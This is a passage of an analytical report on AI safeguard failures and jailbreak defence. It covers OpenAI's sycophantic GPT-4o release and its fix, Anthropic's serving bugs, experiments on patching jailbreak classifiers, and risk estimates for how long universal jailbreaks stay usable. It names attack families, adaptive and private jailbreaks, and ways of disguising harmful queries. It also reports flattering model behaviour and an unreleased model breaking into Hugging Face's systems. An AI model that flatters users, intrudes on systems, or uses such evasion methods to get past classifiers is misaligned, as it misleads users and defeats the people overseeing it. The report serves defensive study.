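OpenAI also faced commercial pressure to make ChatGPT more appealing. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told employees that the newer, safer model was not connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a memo setting a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A flattering version might help meet that goal, just as the April version had done well in the user trial.

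OpenAI changed its release process to make a repeat less likely. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even if the evidence came only from testers' impressions and the user trial looked good. It also planned to let more users try some updates before general release, and to announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. In training, it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

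OpenAI made a more thorough repair with GPT-5 in August, just over three months after the rollback. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that changing a system prompt is easy but has less effect than changing the training. OpenAI therefore scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones.

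### Whether sycophancy returned

Sycophancy became less common in OpenAI's models, but it did not disappear. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested models from different developers and found that every one gave more considerations in favour of a user's view than against it. It found no significant trend in either direction since 2024.

Tests of newer models show why the fault is difficult to remove. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and found that they were often sycophantic by default. An instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight but made them colder. On 110 conversations that tested for coldness, GPT-6 Astra's failure rate rose from 0.9% to 15.5%, and Claude Fable 5.1's from 1.8% to 12.8%. A developer that corrects flattery too strongly may therefore get complaints about coldness instead.

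OpenAI still has to decide what to do when its tests disagree. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for an August 2026 update to ChatGPT, describes one such case. In simulated conversations about self-harm that were designed to be difficult, the share of messages that broke OpenAI's rules rose from 3.3% with the previous model to 9.9% with the new GPT-5.6 Sol. A trial with real users showed no increase in bad answers, and OpenAI released the update while continuing to monitor it and investigate the discrepancy.

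As in April 2025, the company released a model after a good trial despite a warning from another test. This trial was more relevant, since it tested for harmful answers rather than for what people liked. But self-harm conversations are rare in ordinary use, so a trial can easily miss a small increase in bad answers during them.

### Three infrastructure bugs at Anthropic

Accidental faults can also be hard to notice. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three bugs that overlapped in August and early September 2025 in the systems that run its Claude models.

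The first began on 5 August, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could handle much longer texts. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users were affected much more than others. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished rolling out the correction on 18 September.

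The second bug came from a faulty server setting on 25 August. It occasionally made the models choose very unlikely words or characters, which put Thai or Chinese text in English answers or obvious errors in code. It affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic rolled the change back. The company then added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

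The third bug was in the compiler, the software that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for Google's AI chips. The system used a fast, approximate method to find the most probable next words, but it sometimes dropped the most probable one. Anthropic had added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024. Its engineers removed the workaround on 26 August because they believed they had fixed the cause of that problem, but they didn't know it had also been hiding the compiler bug.

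This bug was particularly hard to study because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the behaviour could change when engineers switched on debugging tools. Anthropic rolled back the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. It also rolled back the change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the fault there. It later switched to an exact method of choosing words, which was slightly less efficient.

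Anthropic was slow to find the causes partly because its tests did not detect the decline in quality. Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so its overall results still looked normal. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Users' reports described different symptoms on different platforms, and when complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's server change. In its incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed complaints that had helped it separate the bugs.

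Anthropic promised to use more sensitive tests and to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a programmer who found this insufficient. He objected to the apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code automatically, and to the plan to rely more on general evaluations of the model.

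Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026 that again made answers worse for different users at different times. The first made the model reason less by default, and Anthropic reversed it after users objected. The second introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some long-running sessions. The third was an instruction to keep answers short, which reduced the quality of the code. At first, Anthropic could not easily distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and its tests did not reproduce the problems.

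The time from the start of each fault to its correction varied considerably:

| Fault | Start | Correction or rollback | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery in GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | 29 April | 5 |
| Wrong servers, Sonnet 4 | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Corrupted text, Sonnet 4 | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Dropped words, Haiku 3.5 | 26 August 2025 | 4 September | 9 |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
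| Deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to be brief | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

Anthropic took 30 days to correct the routing bug, whereas Bishop and Bloomfield's *N*/(*eT*) bound assumes immediate correction. The bug grew worse in that time only because of an unrelated server change, and correcting the routing was enough to end it.

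## Experiments on patching jailbreaks from a few examples

Unlike a patch for a routing bug, a patch for a jailbreak also has to stop the attacks people try next. Since late 2024, several research groups have measured how well patches stop attacks other than the ones that prompted them.

### One example from each family

Peng and colleagues tested their proposal for "rapid response" in November 2024. They ran six published families of jailbreak (PAIR, ReNeLLM, Skeleton Key, many-shot jailbreaking, Crescendo and Cipher) against OpenAI's GPT-4o and two smaller models, from Meta and Mistral. A classifier screened the requests to each model.

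The experiments used three sets of attacks, each with its own 100 harmful requests. The defender was allowed to see successful jailbreaks from the first set. The second set used the same kinds of attack on new requests. The third used an altered version of each kind of attack, to imitate a misuser who modifies a jailbreak to get round a patch.

All five defences first have a language model write imitations of an observed jailbreak, up to 1,000 per family, aimed at other harmful requests. One defence retrains the classifier on these imitations and an equal number of harmless prompts. Another turns the imitations into text-matching rules. A third trains a simpler statistical filter, a fourth shows the classifier the most similar known attacks whenever it judges a request, and the fifth adds a protective reminder to the end of each user's prompt.

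Retraining the classifier worked best. After a single example from each family, it cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on the same kinds of attack and more than 15-fold on the altered ones. The text-matching rules also cut the rate more than 15-fold on the same kinds of attack, but they lost much more of their effect when the attacks changed.

Much of the benefit came from the number of imitations. When Peng and colleagues retrained the classifier on only the observed jailbreaks, repeated many times, 12% of attacks still succeeded on average across the original and altered kinds. With the full 1,000 imitations per family, about 1.3% did. The imitations helped the rules and the statistical filter less, roughly halving their attack success rates. Using a more capable model to write the imitations also helped the retrained classifier, though less consistently. A developer can therefore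 improve a patch by using more computing power, without waiting to see more attacks.

All five defences made the system refuse slightly more harmless prompts when Peng and colleagues tested them on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The retrained classifier added the fewest refusals, partly because the researchers set its threshold to keep refusals at their previous level on the training data, where the harmless prompts also came from WildChat. A developer whose customers ask about other things might see more false positives.

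The experiment also gave the defender a successful jailbreak to start from. Peng and colleagues assumed that a developer can recognise harmful answers after sending them, so their results show how well the fix works but not how likely the developer is to notice the failure.

### Training on earlier attacks and testing on later ones

Peng and colleagues decided how the attacks in their experiment would change. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test in which the changes came from the attackers. The company took about 16,000 prompts that its red team had written for the *Constitutional Classifiers* study and split them in half by date. It generated imitations of the earlier attacks, trained a classifier on them and tested it on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%.

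The later prompts reflect whatever the testers went on to try, so this split imitates real use better than a set of alterations chosen by researchers. The two halves are still linked, because many of the same people probably contributed to both, and a person's later attempts tend to resemble their earlier ones.

A 20-fold cut in the success rate matters less to a misuser who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 11% chance of success, a misuser would need six attempts for an even chance of getting through. At 0.53%, they would need about 130. A patient person could still make that many attempts in an afternoon, and a program could make them faster, but 130 failed attempts from one account are much easier for the developer to detect than six.

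Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another one to two hours, but deploying it could take days. Most of the response time *D* goes on noticing the jailbreak and deploying the fix, so a faster training method would barely shorten it. Anthropic also expected some attacks to get round such retraining and require a different kind of defence.

The patch did block more harmless requests in at least one area. On a set of graduate-level biology questions, false positives rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought that adding harmless advanced biology to the training data could probably reverse this. If it could not, and each patch raised false positives by the same 3.6 percentage points, the classifier would block more than half of those questions after ten patches.

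### Detectors that retrain every week

A single before-and-after comparison cannot show whether a classifier keeps up over many months. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. Most of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. The researchers used archived vote counts to estimate which of 76 posted jailbreaks people were using each day, then paired them with harmful requests. They added about 900 more jailbreaks from forums and other collections after checking the labels by hand.

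They trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. They then retrained it every week on all the prompts so far, using its own classifications as labels. This cut the share missed over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%, and the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless prompts. Labeling every prompt by hand gave the same result.

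Self-training worked because the popular jailbreaks changed slowly. Each week's detector could recognise most of the next week's attacks, so its labels were nearly all correct. Self-training also needed enough hand-labelled data at the start. With one week of this data instead of a month, and a looser limit of 0.3% on false positives, the self-trained detector caught 97.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 99.8% for a detector trained with continued human labelling.

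The detector did much worse when the attacks changed abruptly. Piet and colleagues tested it on two families of automated attacks, AutoDAN and GCG, that were absent from the data. Of the attacks that produced harmful answers, it caught 10% from AutoDAN and 14% from GCG. Further self-training would be unlikely to help, because the detector would label the jailbreaks it missed as harmless and then learn from those labels.

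Piet and colleagues therefore built a separate monitor that tests whether a suspected jailbreak also gets a model to answer other harmful questions. This monitor caught 51% of the successful AutoDAN attacks and 79% of the successful GCG ones. It can only begin once the model has produced a harmful answer, so it helps a developer find a new jailbreak but does not prevent its first use.

### Patches in a commercial product

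By 2026 at least one company was running a similar process on live traffic. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen et al., 2026) describes a classifier that the Chinese technology company Sangfor sells to protect its customers' language models. When staff confirm a new kind of threat, they supply at least 30 examples. AI agents then generate about 4,000 harmful and harmless prompts, check them, retrain the classifier and test it. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did everything by hand. In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the other, which used languages with little training data, and staff took over.

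The study followed six of these threats: three jailbreak families and three harmful subjects that the classifier had not covered. Ming and colleagues tested every version of the classifier on every threat, so their results show how much earlier updates helped with a threat before it had its own update. The scores below fall both when a classifier misses harmful requests and when it blocks harmless ones, and a perfect score is 100.

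| Threat, in the order of the updates | Original classifier | Just before its own update | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in classical Chinese | 73 | 73 | 97 |
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 22 | 25 | 99 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61 | 70 | 99 |
| Help with gambling | 52 | 60 | 99 |
| Role-play framing | 84 | 87 | 98 |
| Mathematical symbols | 58 | 69 | 97 |

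Earlier updates raised the classifier's score on a threat by only 3 to 11 points, while the update for that threat raised it by 11 to 74. A patch for one family did carry over to other attacks in that family. The classifier scored 92 to 97 on published attacks that the researchers had reproduced and kept out of training. But the patched classifier would have done little better than the original against a misuser who switched to a different family.

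Ming and colleagues' results are more encouraging about false positives. The original classifier blocked 67% of harmless role-play prompts, and the update cut this to under 2% because half the new training data was harmless. After six updates, scores had risen on five of six general safety tests and dropped by 0.2 points on the other. So at least this kind of classifier can avoid the steady growth in false positives that Anthropic's biology result might suggest. The updates also kept their effect, and the score for classical Chinese was still 96 at the end. Each round retrains the original base model on all the accumulated data, so engineers can discard a bad update without losing the earlier patches.

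These timings do not include the period before anyone noticed the threat. Some threats went unnoticed until a customer, such as a bank, pointed out requests that the classifier had let through.

### Training against an attacker that keeps changing

Training against a wider range of attacks seems to generalize better to new kinds of attack. In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier over 20 rounds against an automated attacker whose stock of methods grew from 50 to 200. They then tested it on attack families they had kept out of the whole process. The share of these attacks that got through fell from 54% for an early version of the classifier to 26% for the last one. When the attacker's stock stayed at 50 methods, the share fell only to 49%.

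So training on more varied attacks roughly halved the success rate of unfamiliar attack families, a much smaller reduction than the 15-fold and 20-fold cuts that Peng and colleagues and Anthropic found for attacks closer to the training examples. *DARWIN* also shows why the training needs harmless prompts. A version trained without them let through only 25% of a set of harmless requests that classifiers often block by mistake, compared with 80% for the full version.

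Qi and colleagues also saved copies of the attacker and the classifier at several stages and ran every attacker against every classifier. Each attacker had up to 60 attempts per request and could change its approach after a failure. An attacker from a later stage succeeded on 84% of requests against an early classifier. Later classifiers resisted the earlier attackers better, but newly developed attacks still got through. Qi and colleagues call this a "recurring attack-defense gap".

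The defence in *GuardrailAgent* (2026) also improves with use. Its jailbreak detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80% after it had processed about 90 adversarial prompts on average.

### Altered attacks and adaptive attacks

Most of these experiments tested only altered attacks, which differ from the one the developer saw but were changed without regard to the patch. They did not test adaptive attacks, in which someone tries attacks on the patched system and revises the ones that fail.

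Peng and colleagues chose their altered versions in advance. Anthropic's red team wrote the later prompts before the new classifier existed, so the team could not learn from its refusals. Piet and colleagues explicitly assume an attacker who either does not know about the detector or does not design jailbreaks to avoid it. The threats in Sangfor's traffic came from real use, but Ming and colleagues tested the updates on held-out traffic and on reproduced attacks, and did not track what blocked users did next. *DARWIN* comes closest to testing adaptation, but its attacker was a program that faced only a classifier, without the account bans and human investigators of a commercial service.

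This difference can be very large. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to break 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most had originally reported rates near zero. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a similar gap for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Defences that had stopped nearly all of a fixed set of attacks let through up to 50% when the attacker adapted. The same study found that training on generated attacks is brittle when the attacks cover too few strategies. This is a concern for rapid response, which deliberately generates imitations that use the same strategy as the jailbreak the developer observed.

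A supporter of rapid response could reply that these defences were not updated during the attacks, whereas a developer that patches quickly expects people to break each version and plans to patch again. On this view, the useful measure is how long the next break takes, which a 90% success rate after an unlimited search does not show. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to the favourable results, because a 0.53% success rate on old prompts does not show how long the next break will take either.

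By the earlier formula for the exposure share, a five-day response and a 40-day search leave a bypass open 11% of the time. If a patch made success 20 times rarer, as in Anthropic's test, and misusers kept sending the same mix of attacks at random, the next search would take 800 days and the share would fall to 0.6%. If they instead switched to a family that the patch did not cover and found a jailbreak there in another 40 days, the share would stay at 11%. Sangfor's results suggest that switching families could often work.

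Tests on altered attacks are still informative about people who copy jailbreaks. In 2023, a website with a few dozen popular prompts could supply many users, few of whom could write their own. A patch that blocks a shared jailbreak and its close variants stops most of these people until someone more capable publishes another. It is much less certain to stop a skilled misuser or anyone in contact with one.

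Attackers may also learn to exploit the patching process. Peng and colleagues warn that people who know a developer's rapid response technique may be able to design attacks that exploit its peculiarities, and they call for research on this. An attacker could also feed misleading examples into the training data. Ming and colleagues have a person confirm each new threat partly for this reason, even though it slows the process.

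### The missing experiment

To close the gap, researchers would have to let people attack a system, patch the system, and then let the same people attack it again. A developer could recruit skilled testers and pay them for each universal jailbreak they found in a copy of its deployed system. The test questions could cover harmless information that the classifier had been trained to protect, so a successful jailbreak would not reveal anything dangerous.

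After each successful jailbreak, the developer's response team would receive only what its ordinary monitoring had recorded, because the tester's own account would make the patch better than it would be in practice. The team would build a patch that keeps false positives under a fixed limit, then return the system to the testers. The researchers would record how many hours each tester worked before finding the next jailbreak, and repeat the cycle at least ten times.

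A comparison group would test a system whose developer blocked only the exact prompts that had worked. If both groups took about the same time to find the next jailbreak, the broader patches would add little protection. Some testers in each group would also receive a description of the patching technique, to check Peng and colleagues' warning.

The resulting series of search times would show whether *A* grows, stays level or shrinks as patches accumulate. *D* would come from the response team's own times, including the delay in noticing a jailbreak that nobody reported.

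Such a study would take a lot of work but be feasible. Ten testers who each needed 40 hours per jailbreak would spend 4,000 hours on ten rounds. The red team for *Constitutional Classifiers* spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on an early version of Anthropic's system.

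## Anthropic's 2025 estimate of how long dangerous jailbreaks stay usable

Without an experiment of that kind, a developer can only estimate how often misusers will have a working jailbreak. In a May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would generally be available "for 1 day out of 5–10, or less", which is an exposure share of at most 10% to 20%.

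The estimate applies to models with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, the safeguards and security measures Anthropic uses for models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude Opus 4 was the first model to have these protections.

### What the estimate counts

Anthropic calls a jailbreak "publicly known" if people can easily find it by searching the internet. To count towards the estimate, a jailbreak must also be universal and leave the answers detailed and accurate. When Anthropic introduced the protections, it said they were not meant to stop jailbreaks that work for only a few questions, or to hide single facts such as the chemical formula for sarin.

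Anthropic's scaling policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, required safeguards that were robust to persistent attempts at misuse. Anthropic thought nobody could yet calculate the risk with confidence, so it interpreted this requirement as putting significant obstacles in the most likely routes to a weapon. It acknowledged that someone could read the requirement more strictly, as covering every route, but rejected that reading partly because the policy also required rapid remediation, which only makes sense if some defences are going to fail.

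Anthropic did not publish a calculation behind the estimate. By the earlier formula, a share of 10% to 20% means that misusers take four to nine times as long to find each jailbreak as the developer takes to fix it. If a fix takes five days, misusers must take 20 to 45 days to find the next public jailbreak.

### Why Anthropic expected few open days

The main evidence that such jailbreaks are hard to find came from a public contest. Anthropic asked people to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model guarded by an early version of its classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. Anthropic estimates that those four each spent at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Even after getting seven answers, they needed at least three more hours to get the last one.

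The contestants also got feedback from a grader on how good their answers were, which a misuser would not have. They needed at least 40 rounds of it on the sixth question. Without it, a novice making a weapon might not notice that an answer was wrong.

The 50-hour average leaves out everyone who failed. If the other 335 people had spent ten hours each, the average would be about 890 hours per universal jailbreak. But a few people can find one in 50 hours, or about nine calendar days of full-time work. If one of them published every jailbreak and found the next one nine days after each fix, a five-day response would give an exposure share of 36%.

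Anthropic therefore needs most people with this skill to use it for something else. It argued that few have a reason to attack the classifiers, which block only a narrow range of subjects, and that customers with a legitimate need can apply for an exemption. It also paid $1,500 to $26,000 for each jailbreak reported to its bug bounty program. The top payment works out to $520 an hour for someone who needs 50 hours to find a jailbreak.

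The classifiers that Anthropic deployed were smaller than those in the contest and were allowed to block fewer harmless requests, which might have made them easier to beat. But the new system did well in automated tests, blocking 98.3% of a collection of successful attacks from an earlier bug bounty, compared with 93.1% for a system that had withstood thousands of hours of testing. However, nobody had revised these attacks to get past the new system.

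Anthropic looked for jailbreaks in use by hiring outside firms to watch public forums and black markets, and by running slower, more powerful classifiers over past conversations. Once it knew of a jailbreak, it could often adjust the classifiers within 1 to 10 days. It expected to need weeks or months for attacks that exposed a fundamental weakness, because these might require a new kind of defence.

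One such weakness could use up most of the allowance. If a public jailbreak stayed usable for 60 days while Anthropic developed a new defence, that alone would bring the exposure share to 16% over a year. Anthropic thought it would very likely notice if jailbreaks were available far more often than it expected, and could then consider more burdensome measures. It gave itself 30 days to investigate and correct any change that seriously weakened its argument.

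### Whether a jailbreak weakens the answers

Anthropic expected the risk to be lower still because getting past the classifiers often makes the model's answers worse. In the contest, successful answers averaged 4.8 points for useful detail, compared with 7.0 for a model without safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that part of this difference arose because contestants moved on to the next question as soon as they had a passing score.

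Anthropic tested the effect more directly in a small trial, giving 24 people with scientific training but no biology experience up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight could use only the internet, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a safeguarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The jailbreak group, which got an extra day because of technical problems, still did about as well as the internet group. The group whose model had no safeguards did significantly better than both.

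This is good evidence about that jailbreak, but Anthropic warned against assuming the same of other jailbreaks. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that more capable models lose less of their ability when jailbroken, and they advise developers not to rely on such losses in safety cases.

### Six to twelve open days in 60

Anthropic assumed that a misuser without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. In a 60-day project, an exposure share of 10% to 20% means a jailbreak works on 6 to 12 days. A patient misuser could save up questions and ask dozens of them in an afternoon, so limiting those days helps only if several other conditions hold.

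The estimate depends on a misuser being unable to ask the important questions in advance. The strongest reason to think a project needs continuing access is that someone whose laboratory work goes wrong on day 23 could not have asked about the problem on day 5. But a misuser might get a good plan in one session and carry it out without further help. Anthropic said it could not be confident about how likely this was. It considered sustained advice far more useful to someone with months to spend, and left shorter interactions out of its main analysis.

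The waits between open days must also be long enough to delay the project, and an exposure share does not measure their length. If jailbreaks work for one day and then stop working for nine, the share is 10%, and someone who needs advice at a random moment waits four days on average. If they work for five days and then stop for 45, the share is still 10%, but the average wait is 20 days. Someone who needed fresh advice on ten widely separated occasions would lose about 40 days in the first case, which is a nuisance, and about 200 in the second, which might make them give up.

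A misuser must also be unable to switch to another company's model. If five developers offered equally useful models, and each model had a public jailbreak available 10% of the time, independently of the others, at least one model would be open to misuse 41% of the time. If each had a jailbreak available 20% of the time, the figure would be 67%.

Finally, the misuser must depend on public jailbreaks. Someone with a private one does not have to wait for the next open day.

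### Private and purchased jailbreaks

A developer can start work on a public jailbreak as soon as someone posts it. The developer has to discover a private jailbreak first, while the user is trying to hide it. The 1 to 10 days for a fix begin only after that discovery.

Anthropic considered two versions of this threat and judged both unlikely. In the first, a misuser finds a universal jailbreak alone. To get weeks of help from it, the misuser would have to find it well before bounty hunters, other testers and people who post jailbreaks online did. In the second, the misuser buys one. The seller would have to avoid every customer who might report it, including bounty hunters, who could profit by buying the jailbreak if it sold for less than the bounty. The purchase could also attract attention.

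The argument about buyers is fairly strong for jailbreaks that are sold to many people, but a seller who deals with one trusted customer avoids most of the problem.

The argument about lone misusers depends on whether other people would soon find the same jailbreak. RAND found that outsiders rediscovered only 0.9% of secret software vulnerabilities in a typical 90-day period. A jailbreak rediscovered at that rate would almost certainly outlast a 60-day project. People may find the same jailbreaks of one company's classifiers more often, because many testers are attacking the same narrow target, but Anthropic did not publish a rediscovery rate.

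By February 2026 Anthropic had changed its assessment. In a Risk Report, the type of document that has replaced the safeguards report, Anthropic called it "plausible" that a misuser would find a private universal jailbreak, though it still listed this among the less likely threats. It dropped its earlier argument that others would find the same jailbreak first, and pointed out that extensive testing had revealed only a limited number of universal jailbreaks, most of which seemed to make the answers much worse. Many also exploited overlapping weaknesses, so fixing a known jailbreak might also block some that nobody had reported.

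That last point matters because it would let a developer block a private jailbreak without detecting it. Sangfor's results give some reason for caution, since an update for one family of attacks did little against the others. A misuser whose private jailbreak exploited an unusual weakness could keep using it through many rounds of fixes.

Anthropic had meanwhile become less able to rely on its own monitoring to find private jailbreaks. In October 2024 it planned to detect new jailbreaks in two ways, through a bug bounty and through slower classifiers run after the event. In February 2026 it wrote that it had given the classifiers less emphasis because their results were not "actionable enough to prioritize". The bug bounty reveals only the jailbreaks that people choose to report.

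### What happened after May 2025

In the same Risk Report, Anthropic said it knew of no public universal jailbreaks in the nine months since the new classifiers launched in May 2025. If jailbreaks had followed the estimated pattern of five days with a usable jailbreak and then 45 without one, five or six would have appeared in that time. The original estimate therefore looks too pessimistic for public jailbreaks, unless Anthropic missed some.

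Anthropic's outside firms had not found any universal jailbreaks in private spaces either. The company said it was hard to tell whether none existed there or the firms had failed to get into the right places.

However, Anthropic had learned of jailbreaks through the bug bounty and outside testers. It had fixed all but the latest, though the ones it fixed "took longer to remediate than we had hoped". Anthropic did not say how long, and its description of its response options no longer included the figure of 1 to 10 days. It promised to return to the subject in its next Risk Report.

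These delays matter even though the jailbreaks were not public. Suppose testers report one every 60 days and each takes 30 days to fix. Anthropic would then know of an unfixed jailbreak half the time, while the share of time with a usable public jailbreak stayed at zero. A misuser who found the same jailbreak could use it until it was fixed.

The bounty program also helps explain why none became public. By February 2026 it paid up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak and had averaged more than 100 active participants a month, who had to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Paying people to keep a jailbreak quiet protects the public from those who would copy it, but it also makes the absence of public jailbreaks weak evidence that they are hard to find.

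In May 2025 Anthropic said that if its classifiers were down and the model answered harmful questions, it would treat this as somewhat worse than having a universal jailbreak available. It expected such events to be rare. But the classifiers against biological weapons did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which covers the August 2026 Risk Report. About 50,000 people had access without these classifiers, and they generated around 133 million exchanges over 11 months.

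These users were contractors rather than the general public, and the number of exchanges does not show how many were harmful. Still, nobody on those platforms needed a jailbreak to get past the classifiers, so their exposure share was 100%. The February 2026 Risk Report listed the main groups that could use models without the classifiers and put the remaining exemptions at a few hundred users, but its public version did not mention the contractors.

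Misusers can also avoid the classifiers by making their questions look harmless. In May 2025 Anthropic thought misusers were unlikely to get significant help this way, because it had designed the classifiers to block such attempts. McPhillips, reporting for CNN, describes five later cases in which users got round regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their biological research. Anthropic identified about 35 separate, potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of user activity, though some of this work may have been legitimate. An estimate of how often universal jailbreaks are available would not include any of this work.

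### What company policies now ask for

OpenAI's policy for severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework*, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, explains that a model with "High" biological or chemical capability must have safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it. The company had not yet specified its response to the next level, "Critical".

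OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting these rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another, Astra, might have reached a critical level of ability in cybersecurity. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described an approach that combines monitoring with safeguards that block misuse.

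The rapid remediation requirement in Anthropic's May 2025 policy, as the company quoted it, was to show that it would find and fix jailbreaks "promptly enough" to prevent a meaningful increase in anyone's ability to cause catastrophic harm. Suggested methods included fast patching, keeping records and going to the police. The policy set no number of days, but Anthropic's justification had to cover the time taken to notice a jailbreak. Anthropic in effect met this requirement with its estimate of one day in five to ten.

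The requirement was also part of a firm commitment in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk below acceptable levels. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that one company's restraint could leave the world less safe if its competitors carried on.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, no longer has a separate rule on rapid remediation. It recommends that developers across the industry make "a strong case" that their safeguards are hard to "reliably, sustainably circumvent". They can do this by restricting what the model does, by quickly detecting and acting on misuse, or both. Anthropic cannot commit to following all its industry recommendations on its own, but it promises to keep its classifiers at least as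 robust as the first ones it deployed under ASL-3, and to report changes in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months.

The new wording fits the idea behind the 2025 estimate, since a jailbreak that works for a few days and then stops is not sustained. It gives less guidance about a private jailbreak that lasts for months, because a developer unaware of the jailbreak could still make a strong case from the evidence it has. Anthropic expects to keep meeting the standard for chemical and biological weapons, but says it cannot guarantee this against "continually adaptive attackers".

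## A proposed safety case that allows one month to respond

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, published in May 2025 by Joshua Clymer, Jonah Weinbaum, Robert Kirk and colleagues, sets out a way to calculate the risk from misuse. Its example is an imaginary developer that runs an AI assistant on its own servers. Clymer and colleagues argue that the risk can stay low even if this developer takes a whole month to deal with a dangerous jailbreak. They reason that a novice would usually need longer than that to cause great harm, and that the developer can cut off access if its patches fail.

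In its summary, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the UK AI Security Institute presents the argument as one possible path and expects developers to adapt it. Several of the people who wrote the argument work at the institute.

### The claims and the policies

The main claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not raise the expected harm from some class of risks above a threshold *T*. The developer chooses the unit for *T*, such as deaths or financial damage per year. Three narrower claims support the main one.

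One claim in the safety case is that the assistant could exceed the threshold only by helping novices along a particular route to harm, such as making a certain pathogen. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. Experts have to judge this claim from tests of what the model can do. If they overlook a route, or if the assistant also gives dangerous help to skilled groups, the rest of the argument does not cover that risk.

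The central claim is that help along this route will stay below the threshold as long as the developer keeps its safeguards and follows its policies. To support this claim, the developer must show that it can correct problems within one month of identifying them. It must also cautiously estimate how far the risk could rise in a month if the safeguards suddenly stopped working. If that estimate is still below the threshold, the developer has time to correct the problem.

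The remaining claim is that the safeguards will stay in place as long as people use the assistant. The evidence for this is mostly the developer's own commitments. This claim can fail even without an attacker, as it did on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

The developer follows three policies. It tests the assistant before release and does not release it if the estimated risk is above the threshold. It keeps testing after release, because many more people can then look for jailbreaks and share them. AISI had already recommended regular reassessment for this reason in its principles for evaluating safeguards. Before the estimated risk passes the threshold, the developer strengthens its safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricts access. Clymer and colleagues allow one month for this and call the figure arbitrary.

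### Measuring the time it takes to get round safeguards

Most of the patching experiments measured how often attacks succeeded. Clymer and colleagues propose measuring how long a person needs to succeed.

The developer gives its red team a set of harmful requests covering each stage of the route to harm. The testers can reword the requests, split them up, tackle the easiest ones first, and use anything a novice could get, including other AI models and jailbreaks for sale on black markets. A grader scores each answer between 0 and 1, where 1 means the answer is as helpful as one from the same model without safeguards. For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the time spent getting round the safeguards.

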